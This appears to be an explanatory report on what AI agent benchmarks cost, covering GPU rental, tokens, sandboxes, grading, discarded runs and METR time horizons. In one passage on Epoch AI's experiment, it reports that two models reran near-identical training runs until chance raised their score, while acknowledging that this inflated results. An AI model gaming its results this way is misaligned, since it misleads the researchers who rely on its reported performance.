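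The authors estimate that they spent over $300 on API credits and about $360 on A100 time. If the $360 covers only the 15 main rollouts, the GPU cost at least $2 an hour. They used an 80 GB card although the tasks need no more than 12 GB. A smaller, cheaper GPU would have had enough memory, but experiments might have taken longer on it, and the agents had limited time.

More time did not help here. The agent, which used GPT-5, beat the earlier methods in only one of the 15 rollouts, and its progress usually levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best rollout on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the agent spent most of the extra time on retries. The results may differ from Infrathon's because it is easier to keep speeding up a working program than to invent a better method. Infrathon's newer models may also explain the difference.

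Agents can also waste GPU time without realising it. In one ResearchGym rollout, a training job crashed and its log file stopped changing. Over the next eight hours or more, the agent checked the file at least six times, saw that it was stuck, and decided that the output was probably delayed. Eight lost hours cost $16 on a single A100 at $2 an hour, and would cost $160 on one of Infrathon's eight-GPU tasks at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

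Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, updated in October 2026, has costs for 26 current and older models. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could build better successors without human help. The index has four tasks:

| Task | Hardware and time | Listed cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia | One H100, 24 hours | $37 to $771 |
| Improve a small language-model training program | One H100, 24 hours | $24 to $852 |
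| Improve the scaffold of a judge | No GPU, 12 hours | $8 to $547 |
| Train a 35-billion-parameter model to do financial tasks | 16 RTX PRO 6000s, 30 hours | $30 to $2,901 |

Running all four tasks cost between $99 with Kimi K2.5 and $4,011 with Claude Opus 4.7. It cost $3,038 with GPT-6 Astra and $1,536 with Claude Fable 5.2, which had the best results on the first two tasks. Each figure comes from a single rollout per task. At least one of these figures may be wrong, because Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have identical scores and costs on each of the first two tasks.

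Vals AI does not say whether its listed costs include GPU time, but they almost certainly don't. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing power. At $2.50 an hour, 24 hours on an H100 would cost $60, but four models are listed at $32 or less on the language-model task. The financial task uses 16 GPUs for 30 hours, or 480 GPU-hours, so a cost of $30 would mean renting each GPU for about six cents an hour.

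An evaluator who has to rent the hardware therefore pays for it on top of the listed cost. On the language-model task, rental raises the cost of testing the cheapest model from $24 to $84 and the most expensive from $852 to $912. The most expensive model then costs 11 times as much as the cheapest instead of 36 times. On the financial task, rental adds $480 for every dollar of the hourly GPU price, whichever model the evaluator tests.

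Research outside machine learning can also have a minimum compute cost. *MatHarness* (2026) describes an agent that studies materials by running quantum-mechanical simulations. The project used about 970 GPU-hours and, by the paper's estimate, at most a few tens of dollars' worth of model calls. The token estimate is weak because the project kept no central record of tokens and paid for some of the use through a flat monthly subscription. But it would have to be far too low to overturn the paper's conclusion that computation is the main cost.

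Tokens can still cost more than GPUs if the agent has a large API budget. According to the trade publication R&D World, agents in a 2026 preprint had six days, $3,000 for API fees and some GPU credits to answer the research question of an unpublished paper. Running one H100 for six days costs $360 at $2.50 an hour, so an agent would have to run more than eight continuously to match the API budget.

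### Epoch AI's research-automation experiment

The research group Epoch AI gave agents a much larger GPU budget. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from Epoch's InnovationEval, in which an agent must invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compared the agents' techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the paper that introduced it.

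Each model was allowed 3,000 GPU-hours. Owen and Bye describe the cost only as "thousands of dollars" of GPU time. If the GPUs were H100s, using all the hours would cost $7,500 per model at $2.50 an hour, or $20,640 at Amazon's list price of $6.88. "Thousands of dollars" fits the lower figure better, but the higher price could also fit if the agents didn't use all their hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models wasted some of the GPU time repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Researchers then had to check every claim by hand, which adds salaries to the cost.

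The agents worked on one research problem. A benchmark with 20 problems of this size would need 60,000 GPU-hours per model, or $150,000 at $2.50 an hour. This is probably one reason evaluations with very large GPU budgets tend to have few tasks.

### PaperBench, MLE-bench and RE-Bench

Three older benchmarks still serve as reference points, and they involve different kinds of costs. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. For each paper, the agent cost about $400 in API fees and the grading model cost another $66. Garikaparthi and colleagues list the sum, $466, in their comparison of research benchmarks. For all 20 papers, that comes to $8,000 for the agent and $1,320 for grading. The total of $9,320 is close to the $9,500 at the top of Hugging Face's range for a single evaluation.

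Hardware was a small part of the PaperBench bill. The same comparison lists 12 hours with a 24 GB GPU for each paper, a total of 240 GPU-hours. Even at $2.50 an hour, an H100 price that is too high for such a card, this would add only $600. Running the submitted code for grading takes some additional GPU time.

GPU time becomes a larger share of the total cost as tokens get cheaper. If token prices fell by 90%, PaperBench's token fees would drop from $9,320 to $932 while its GPU cost stayed at $600. The GPU share would rise from 6% to 39%.

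PaperBench also has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, which skips execution and has the judge grade the agent's code only by reading it. This saves GPU time and shortens the grading, but it cannot establish whether the code would reproduce the paper's results. Code-Dev may be good enough for testing whether an agent can write plausible research code, but it is a poor substitute for the full benchmark when testing whether the agent can carry an experiment through to a correct result.

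MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle and allows 24 hours for each, so one run takes 1,800 GPU-hours. That is close to the 1,896 GPU-hours for one model on Infrathon. But MLE-bench needs only a 24 GB GPU, while Infrathon uses 80 GB H100s, so the two runs would have very different prices.

RE-Bench, also from 2024, compares agents with human experts in seven research-engineering environments. A standard attempt runs for eight hours on one to six H100s, or 8 to 48 GPU-hours, which costs $20 to $120 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Garikaparthi and colleagues list a budget of about $123 for RE-Bench. This is probably the API cost of an attempt, since the figure for their own benchmark is an API limit. If so, GPU time could cost between a sixth as much as the API and about the same amount.

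### How current benchmarks limit GPU time

Several 2026 evaluations set a GPU budget separately from the time limit. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well a model chooses experiments, while a separate coding agent carries them out. The model can use 40 GPU-hours on a single H100 within a 120-hour limit. At $2.50 an hour, the GPU costs $100 if the evaluator can release it between experiments, or $300 if it stays reserved for the whole 120 hours.

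*Scientist World* (2026) allows 30 GPU-hours per rollout and at most two GPUs at once. The budget counts the time an agent holds a GPU, regardless of the GPU's speed, so an agent that happens to get a faster card can run more experiments in the same number of GPU-hours. The paper acknowledges this limitation, which affects the fairness of the scores as well as the cost.

*RSIGym* (2026) gives the agent one budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them. The software checks the balance before each operation, shows the agent what it has spent, and stops a training job if the budget runs out. With this cap, evaluators know in advance the most they could pay for these services. The cap also tests how well the agent spends its budget, because an agent that trains too many weak candidates has less left for the good ones.

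The largest budgets are in the preview of the OpenRSI Index, a benchmark under development in which agents try to improve on the methods behind real AI models. The preview lists GPU budgets for one attempt at each of three sample tasks: 5,815 H100-hours for image generation, 18,432 for training language models from scratch, and 20,864 for further training of a 122-billion-parameter model. One attempt at either of the two larger tasks would use more GPU time than all 150 Infrathon rollouts combined.

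### Converting GPU-hours to dollars

The rental price of an H100 depends heavily on the provider. *AquiLLM* (2026) compared prices in September 2026 and found $1.99 to $3.49 an hour at RunPod, a specialist GPU provider, against $6.98 at Microsoft Azure and $6.88 at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The $2.50 that Hugging Face assumes is within the specialist range. *GISTBench* (2026) also gives about $2 to $3 for specialist providers, but for capacity that customers reserve in advance or rent on "spot" terms. Spot machines are cheap because the provider can take them back, which makes them risky for a 24-hour rollout.

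*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang et al., 2026) uses the AWS price of $6.88 an hour to value 144 GPU-hours of reserved cluster time at $990.72. That price also applies to Infrathon because it is for H100s, the GPU Infrathon used. Infrathon's 11,376 GPU-hours cost about $28,000 at $2.50 an hour and about $78,000 at $6.88.

The difference is about $50,000, more than the total token bill for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The table shows the other budgets at both prices, assuming that Epoch AI's experiment used H100s.

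| Benchmark | What the budget covers | GPU-hours | At $2.50 | At $6.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrathon | Six models, 25 tasks | 11,376 | $28,440 | $78,267 |
| | One model, 25 tasks | 1,896 | $4,740 | $13,044 |
| InnovationEval | One model, one research problem | 3,000 | $7,500 | $20,640 |
| Vals RSI Index | One model, language-model task | 24 | $60 | $165 |
| TasteVal | One rollout | 40 | $100 | $275 |
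| RE-Bench | One rollout of 8 hours | 8 to 48 | $20 to $120 | $55 to $330 |
| OpenRSI Index | One attempt, image generation | 5,815 | $14,538 | $40,007 |
| | One attempt, further training | 20,864 | $52,160 | $143,544 |

Renting H100s from a specialist realistically costs $2 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, which puts Infrathon between about $23,000 and $40,000. The AWS price better suits an organisation that must use one of the large cloud companies. Neither price applies to a university using a cluster it already owns, but the list price is still useful for comparing projects.

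AWS rents H100s only in eight-GPU machines, which cost $55.04 an hour each. Most of Infrathon's 12-hour tasks need two GPUs, which would cost $165 per task at the per-GPU price. Renting the whole machine for one such task costs $660, so the evaluator has to run four at a time to get the lower figure. However, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) notes that the machine's price includes its CPUs and memory, which some other providers charge for separately.

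The price of one GPU model can't be used for another. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) gives RunPod's prices for the H200, which is newer than the H100 and has more memory, as $5.29 and $6.35 an hour in November 2026. Even the lower price is about 50% above the highest H100 rate that *AquiLLM* reports from RunPod two months earlier.

*daVinci-Prover* is also a good example of how to report such costs, although its GPUs generated training data rather than running a benchmark. It multiplies 48 GPUs by 20 days to get 23,040 GPU-hours, including failed attempts and idle time. It also gives the provider, the date and the two prices it used. The total is $122,000 to $146,000, which the paper describes as an estimate from public prices, not the amount spent.

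## Sandboxes, grading and discarded runs

A token total for the agents leaves out the costs of the machines they work in, grading, and unusable rollouts. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few projects to publish most of these costs. It is a benchmark for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes a command line.

The researchers ran six agents on 184 desktop tasks from a clean start, three times each. They then ran 2,250 takeover tests to see whether agents could rescue a task that had already gone wrong. Each test starts partway through a task, after the same agent has made a mistake, and the agent gets no warning. One clean-start run of all 184 tasks cost about $260 in API fees with either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT 5.5, and grading it cost about $120 more.

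### What a sandbox costs

A sandbox bill usually covers processor cores, memory and storage from when the machine starts until someone deletes it. As with reserved GPUs, the evaluator normally pays for idle time, such as the wait while the model generates its next step.

A slower agent needs more sandbox time for the same tasks. The average clean-start rollout took 37.6 minutes with Claude Opus 4.8 and 9.2 minutes with GPT 5.5, so a run needed 115 sandbox-hours with Claude and 28 with GPT 5.5.

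Suppose a desktop sandbox has four cores at $0.04 an hour each, 8 GB of memory at $0.01 per GB an hour, and disk space for another cent an hour. It would cost $0.25 an hour in total. The Claude run's 115 hours would then cost $29 in sandbox time, and the GPT 5.5 run would cost $7. Sandboxes would make up 7% of the Claude run's $409 total, which also includes API fees and grading. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour for its own hosted agent sessions, and at that rate the 115 hours would cost $9.

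The table shows the project's full machine time. Each of the six agents made 552 clean-start rollouts. Three of them ran on the project's own GPUs instead of an API, as did a seventh agent, ReRail-35B-A3B, which the researchers trained. ReRail only took over where other agents had failed, and its GPU-hours include 1,152 for training.

| Agent | Minutes per clean-start rollout | Minutes per takeover | Number of takeovers | Sandbox-hours, clean start | Sandbox-hours, takeovers | GPU-hours |
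|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.6 | 69.5 | 139 | 345 | 161 | – |
| GPT 5.5 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 69 | 84 | 12 | – |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.5 | 49.4 | 175 | 282 | 144 | – |
| EvoCUA-32B | 25.1 | 15.9 | 613 | 234 | 162 | 3,168 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 7.6 | 7.5 | 683 | 69 | 86 | 1,245 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.9 | 10.1 | 571 | 147 | 96 | 1,935 |
| ReRail-35B-A3B | – | 10.1 | 1,359 | – | 228 | 2,974 |
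| **Total** | | | **3,609** | **1,161** | **889** | **9,322** |

Clean starts and takeovers together used 2,050 sandbox-hours. At $0.25 an hour, these cost about $513, equal to 3% of the $16,493 the project spent on API calls. Sandboxes would have to cost more than $4 an hour to match what the project spent on grading.

The table probably undercounts the sandbox-hours. The takeovers by the first six agents add up to 2,250, one for each test state, but the paper describes three runs per state. The grading costs also suggest that the table counts only one of the three. The paper uses the same $120 for grading a clean-start run of 184 rollouts and for grading one agent's takeovers at one stage of the task. These takeover groups average 67 states, so three runs per state would make about 200 rollouts, close to the 184 in a clean-start run. Counting all three runs would raise the total to about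 3,800 sandbox-hours. The table also leaves out the machines that generated the training data, so it is a better guide to the cost of an evaluation than of the whole project.

Other benchmarks need more machines per rollout. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast computer-use agents work, puts the agent in one sandbox and the desktop in another. Its task times exclude preparation and grading, so an evaluator who budgets from them would underestimate the hours needed. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer infrastructure, runs each of its 12 tasks three times and builds a new environment for each attempt, so testing one agent means paying for set-up 36 times.

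### Running sandboxes in parallel

Running the Claude tasks one after another would take 115 hours, or nearly five days. With 32 sandboxes it would take about three and a half hours, but the evaluator would still pay for 115 machine-hours. Adding more sandboxes shortens the wait until every rollout has its own, at which point the wait is as long as the slowest rollout.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) used hundreds of virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which cut evaluations from weeks to hours. Its software creates a machine for each task, copies in the files, enforces the time limit, collects the logs and deletes the machine, which would otherwise keep adding to the bill. The software can also assign GPU machines only to the tasks that need them.

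To run agents in parallel, HAL's team had to build the Azure system from scratch, which the paper describes as a significant engineering project. Parallel runs can also exceed a model provider's rate limits by sending many requests at once. The evaluator then pays for the sandboxes while the agents wait.

The costs are very different when the evaluator also hosts the model. In CUA-Recovery, each locally hosted agent handled one rollout at a time on a server with eight AMD MI308X GPUs. Running 32 sandboxes at once could therefore occupy 256 GPUs, all reserved even while the agents waited for the desktop to respond.

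These agents had no API fees, but they weren't cheap to run. One clean-start run with EvoCUA-32B took 624 GPU-hours. To match the $260 API bill for Claude Opus 4.8, each GPU would have to rent for about 42 cents an hour. Serving several rollouts from the same GPUs would probably reduce the cost a lot, so the 256 GPUs reflect this set-up more than what open models generally need.

### The judge's share of the bill

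Grading made up 32% of the combined API and grading bill for a clean-start run with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT 5.5. Across the project, the researchers graded 72 groups of rollouts at $120 each, for a total of $8,640, or 52% of the API total. Grading was more expensive relative to API fees across the project than in those runs, partly because the locally hosted agents had no API fees of their own but still needed a paid judge.

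| Part of the API bill | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | $2,849 | 17% |
| Grading | $8,640 | 52% |
| Building tasks and training data | $5,004 | 30% |
| **Total** | **$16,493** | |

Some of these amounts are estimates. The paper assumes that a takeover cost $1.41 with either Claude or GPT 5.5, the same as the average clean-start task, even though it estimates that Claude's takeovers lasted almost twice as long. If the takeover costs also count only one run in three, running the agents cost about $3,900, and grading still cost more than twice as much.

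The judge, GPT 5.6 Terra, is expensive because it checks one item on the marking scheme at a time, and for each item it receives the agent's whole record of actions along with the screenshots. If a task has ten items, the judge receives the same record ten times.

The record comes before the item in the prompt, so a provider can read the record from the cache after the first call, which lowers the cost. If cached input costs a tenth of the full price, ten readings cost about as much as two uncached ones, before any charge for storing the cache.

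Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient*, an October 2026 post about the company's evaluation service, describes other savings. Engineers moved the fixed instructions to the start of each judge prompt, which raised the cached share of input from under 1% to about 70% for judges of agents. With discounts of 50% to 90% on cached input, this would cut the input bill by 35% to 63%. They also had the judge score five or six criteria in one call, which reduced input tokens by 61% to 71%.

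The second method suits long agent records better, because the record is usually much longer than the instructions and changes with every rollout. But it may save little if the judge already reads the record from a cache. Either change could affect the grades. Microsoft got identical scores after reordering the prompts, but tested only five to seven examples for each type of judge. The CUA-Recovery judge agreed with human graders on 75 of 80 tasks and was stricter on the other five. Anyone who changed its prompt to save money would need to repeat the comparison with human graders.

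Grading's share of the cost varies widely between benchmarks. It was a tiny part of the bill for WebArena-Pro's coding agents and 14% of PaperBench's API bill, but on Infrathon the judges used more GPU time than the agents did. A budget should therefore base the grading cost on a few graded rollouts instead of a standard percentage.

### Failed and discarded rollouts

Published rates of infrastructure failure range from under 1% to more than a quarter. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software*. They excluded about 27% of trials from their failure analysis because of problems including sandbox crashes, interrupted model services, login errors and set-ups that took too long.

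If 27% of attempts fail, an evaluator needs an average of 1.37 attempts for each usable result. The bill won't necessarily rise by 37%, because the cost of a failed attempt depends on when it fails. A sandbox that fails to start wastes a few minutes of machine time, while one that crashes near the end wastes almost a whole rollout. To estimate the loss, an evaluator needs to know both the number of failed attempts and their cost.

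Anthropic measured how sandbox resource limits affect failures on Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), 5.8% of tasks failed for infrastructure reasons when the system stopped any sandbox that exceeded its specified resources. The rate fell to 2.1% when sandboxes could use up to three times the specification, and to 0.5% with no limit.

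Reserving three times the resources may cost more than it saves. For a 37.6-minute rollout in the hypothetical $0.25-an-hour sandbox, it adds about 31 cents but saves an average of about 5 cents by avoiding a 3.7% chance of losing $1.41 in API fees. A better option is to reserve the normal amount and let the sandbox borrow spare capacity for short peaks, which is close to what Anthropic recommends. Benchmark reports still need to state the resource limit because it can change the results. Scores were six percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

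Published averages can leave out the cost of failed runs. *Group of Skills* (2026), a study of how agents retrieve stored instructions, excludes infrastructure failures from both its average scores and its average token counts. This is fair to the agents, but anyone who multiplies the average token count by the number of tasks will underestimate the bill. *SkillsBench* (2026) instead gives a score of zero to rollouts that end in a runtime error. Only 78 of 9,396 rollouts (0.8%) ended this way, but that count covers trials selected for publication, so the rate across all attempts may have been higher.

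Timeouts are a separate problem because they are usually valid results. Over half of the failed trials in the Terminal-Bench audit ran out of time, so each used its full allowance of sandbox time. About 12% of all timed-out trials still passed because the agent had already done the work, so stopping slow rollouts early would save money but lose some successes.

Faulty tasks waste money even when every machine works. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, including tests that rejected correct solutions. In the conference version of the study, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that 28.8% of the tokens spent on failed trials of the tasks they later changed went on work that the repaired benchmark accepts as solvable.

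Repairs to a benchmark can also make old results unusable. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show how much work an update requires. Evaluators have to run the agents again when the first number changes, but only have to regrade the saved work when the second changes, and old results remain valid when the third changes. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and changed the resource limits, so it requires new runs. A leaderboard run on this version took 6.5 billion tokens with Claude Opus 5 and 21.6 billion with Sonnet 5. Saving each agent's final files is cheap by comparison, and it lets evaluators regrade the work when only the tests change.

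HAL discarded a set of expensive evaluations because the scaffold they used, from the official repository of the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench, contained real test tasks among its worked examples. The researchers discovered the leak only after finishing the runs, when they used language models to search the logs. The paper calls the cost significant but gives no amount. Checking the scaffold's examples, or the logs of a small trial run, might have exposed the leak for much less. At HAL's average of $1.84 per rollout, ten trial rollouts would cost about $18.

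Model providers can also invalidate a comparison by changing the model during an evaluation. On the day a new version of DeepSeek R1 came out, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the old version's name. Results from before and after the switch aren't comparable, so an evaluator who was partway through would have to repeat some of the work. ZenML also describes an evaluation operation in which one or two whole model runs become invalid every month.

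### Human review and human baselines

CUA-Recovery's API total excludes payments to the ten graduate students who labelled the failed rollouts, marking where each error began, when it became visible and what kind it was. Each received $100 per "labelling group", so the work cost $1,000 if each student labelled one group, and more if they labelled several. A second person also labelled 30% of the rollouts from three of the agents, and a third settled disagreements.

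Software can help people choose which tasks to review. The automated audit of Terminal-Bench flagged 71% of the tasks on the final list of repairs, and 57% of the tasks it flagged were on that list. Reviewers using it would check about 35 tasks instead of 89, and those would include 20 of the 28 defective ones. These rates may overstate the audit's accuracy, because the audit helped produce the list. Used alone, it would have missed eight defective tasks, so a benchmark's first release still needs a full human review.

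A human baseline, which measures how well people do on the same tasks, can cost more than testing an agent. RE-Bench gives its human experts eight hours for each attempt. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, one attempt would cost $800, while the budget for an agent's attempt is about $123.

Costs like these encourage small human baselines. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can set up software for deployment, had one junior engineer attempt 25 tasks once each. One person is too few to establish a typical human score, but the engineer solved a task that every agent had failed, which showed that the task was possible. Evaluators can reuse a human baseline for each new model, but they may have to pay for some attempts again if the tasks change.

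## How cost grows with the length of the task

When an agent takes four times as many steps, its input tokens can cost fifteen times as much, because the scaffold resends the growing conversation at each step.

### Why input grows faster than steps

Suppose the first call contains a fixed prompt of *P* tokens, with the instructions and the list of tools. Each step then adds *a* tokens to the history, made up of the model's reply and whatever the tool returned. The second call contains *P* + *a* tokens, the third *P* + 2*a*, and the last of *n* calls *P* + (*n* − 1)*a*. Added together, they come to:

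> **Total input = nP + a × n(n − 1) / 2**

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows roughly with its square. If *P* is 5,000 and *a* is 2,000, the two terms are equal at six steps, and the second is larger after that. A 50-step rollout uses 2.7 million input tokens, which cost $21.60 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million. A 200-step rollout uses 40.8 million, which cost $326.

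Caching removes most of this cost. The model has already processed 40.4 million of the long rollout's input tokens in earlier calls, so only 403,000 are new. If cached input costs a tenth of the full price, the input costs as much as 4.4 million full-price tokens, about a ninth of what it would cost without caching. Even with caching, going from 50 steps to 200 multiplies the bill by 12, compared with 15 without it.

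With these figures, the cost of rereading old text overtakes the cost of new text after about 20 steps. With Fable 5.2's larger discount, which cuts cached input to a fortieth of the full price, this happens after about 80 steps. A larger discount therefore delays the steep rise in cost, but a long enough rollout will still reach it.

The shape of the curve changes only if the scaffold stops sending the full history. If it replaces the history with a 3,000-token summary after every 25 steps, the conversation no longer grows without limit, and total input rises almost in proportion to the number of steps. The table shows the input cost of each method, converted to full-price tokens. It includes the input for writing the summaries but excludes output and any cache storage charge.

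| Method | 50 steps | 200 steps | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no caching | 2.7 million | 40.8 million | 15 times |
| Full history, cached at a tenth of the price | 0.36 million | 4.4 million | 12 times |
| Summary every 25 steps, no caching | 1.6 million | 6.7 million | 4.3 times |
| Summary every 25 steps, with caching | 0.25 million | 1.1 million | 4.2 times |

Summaries lose detail, so the agent may have to reopen files it has already read or repeat a failed experiment. They also change the agent under test, so someone who adds them halfway through a sweep to save money can't compare the later scores with the earlier ones.

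Real steps also vary in size, and a large addition costs the most when it comes early. If an agent prints a 20,000-token log file at step 10 of 200, the scaffold sends that file 190 more times, or 3.8 million tokens in total. On Fable 5.2, this costs about $30 without caching and about 90 cents with it. Limiting the length of tool output is one of the easier ways to control the bill, as long as the agent can still find the lines it needs.

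### Evidence from long rollouts

The scientific version of Terminal-Bench fits the formula well. GPT-5.6 Sol used 8.4 billion tokens over 210 rollouts, an average of 40 million per rollout, which is close to the 200-step example. The low average price per token implies that at least 97% of the tokens came from the cache, and the formula gives 99% for 200 steps. Other combinations of step count and step size would produce the same total, so this doesn't establish how many steps the agent took. But the cached share is unlikely to be that high unless the scaffold sent a long history many times.

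*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the maximum length of rollouts. The benchmark asks agents to predict research outcomes, such as which of four new papers will receive the most citations. The agent works offline with an archive of earlier papers and has a limit of 15, 30 or 50 messages, where a message is one exchange with the environment. With the figures used above, an agent that reached its limit would read 285,000 tokens at 15 messages, about a million at 30 and 2.7 million at 50. Raising the limit by a factor of 3.3, from 15 to 50 messages, would therefore multiply the input by 9.5.

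Ye and colleagues found that agents often used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as the same model answering directly. This confirms that agents are expensive, but it is a weak test of the formula, because an agent that made 15 to 50 calls of the same size, with no growing history, would also fall within that range.

Most models became more accurate with more messages. Claude models gained the most, and GPT models levelled off earlier. The benefit of working as an agent also depended on the kind of question. With 50 messages, accuracy rose from almost zero to about two-thirds on questions about professors' research and by about ten percentage points on citations, but hardly changed on predicting conference awards. An evaluator could save many tokens by allowing a high message limit only on the questions that benefit from it, but agents would then not work under the same conditions on every question.

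Ye and colleagues used a language model to examine the records of 1,759 rollouts and found that 28.7% had reached the message limit without finishing. In over half of those, the agent kept repeating searches or the same attempts at debugging. This repetition is especially expensive because it tends to come at the end of a rollout, when each call is longest. In a 50-step rollout with the figures above, the second half accounts for 73% of the input.

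Software that detects repeated commands could stop such a rollout early. Stopping whenever the score has stalled is riskier. On Infrathon, the GPU benchmark with limits of 12 and 24 hours, Hu and colleagues found that 51 of 150 rollouts set a new best score after going at least a quarter of their time without one. In 29 of those rollouts, the new score was more than 1% higher. On a video-compression task, one agent's best score stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours and then rose to 8.58.

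Splitting one long Infrathon rollout into four short ones reduces the token bill but not the GPU bill. In the example above, an agent reads 10.8 million tokens over four rollouts of 50 steps, about a quarter of what it reads over one rollout of 200 steps. But agents did worse on whole systems in the short rollouts, so the cheaper design can underestimate what an agent can do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that newer models gain more than older ones from extra computation during a task. A token limit that was high enough for last year's models may therefore cut off this year's while they are still making progress. An evaluator who keeps the old limit saves money but may report too low a score.

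### METR's time horizon

The number of steps depends on the agent, so it is a poor measure of task length. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures length by how long the task takes a human. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks each model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

To calculate it, METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates success to human time. The curve has this form:

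> **Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *β* is 1, it solves a third of tasks that are twice as long as its horizon and two-thirds of those that are half as long.

METR (2026) explains that the horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace, not how long the agent works, and that models usually finish much faster than people. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

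In early 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are now doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

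The update also suggests why such tests are becoming more expensive to build and grade. Human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. At $120 an hour, one human attempt at a 40-hour task would cost $4,800, and METR would need several attempts to get a reliable average. Some of the new tasks require judgement that software can't grade. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff had to score the results. None of the designs was good enough to use, though Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

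Time horizons are a risky basis for forecasting costs because tasks don't get harder at a steady rate as they get longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the systems rose steadily with the time a human needs, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. If cost follows difficulty, forecasts based on tasks of a few minutes will underestimate the cost of tasks that take hours.

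The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Any estimate of an agent's cost per hour of human work would shift by the same factor, because it is calculated by dividing by the horizon.

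### The dispute over hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether agents were improving as fast as METR's chart suggested or whether evaluators were simply spending more on them. If a model can do tasks three times as long but costs ten times as much to run, the chart shows progress that few people can afford to use.

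Ord measures an agent's "hourly" cost, which is the cost of attempting a task at the model's time horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. Ord couldn't use METR's total spending for this because METR wants the best performance a model can achieve, so it keeps spending until the results stop improving, and sometimes well beyond that point. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon rises with the budget per task.

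On this chart, a model's horizon at first grows faster than its cost, then more slowly, and finally levels off. Ord calls the point with the lowest hourly cost the "sweet spot". The cost at that point ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, even at their sweet spots.

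Costs rose steeply beyond the sweet spot. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The cost per task rose about 25-fold while the length rose less than threefold. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. One attempt would cost $525, and since half the attempts fail, each success would cost about $1,050, compared with $180 for a person doing the same task.

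Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but pointed out weaknesses in it. The chart covers only a few models, and METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI reasoning models from those of o1, an expensive earlier model, so the true costs of o3 and GPT-5 could be several times lower.

A later reply to Ord used METR's data on individual rollouts and reached the opposite conclusion. For recent frontier models working near their horizons, a successful rollout typically cost about 3% of what a person would be paid to do the same task, and this ratio had not risen from one generation of models to the next.

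The reply also tested what would happen if companies capped spending at a fixed fraction of the human cost. It defines an affordable horizon as the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing within the limit. Limits from a quarter down to a thirty-second of the human cost shortened this horizon, but it still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no limit.

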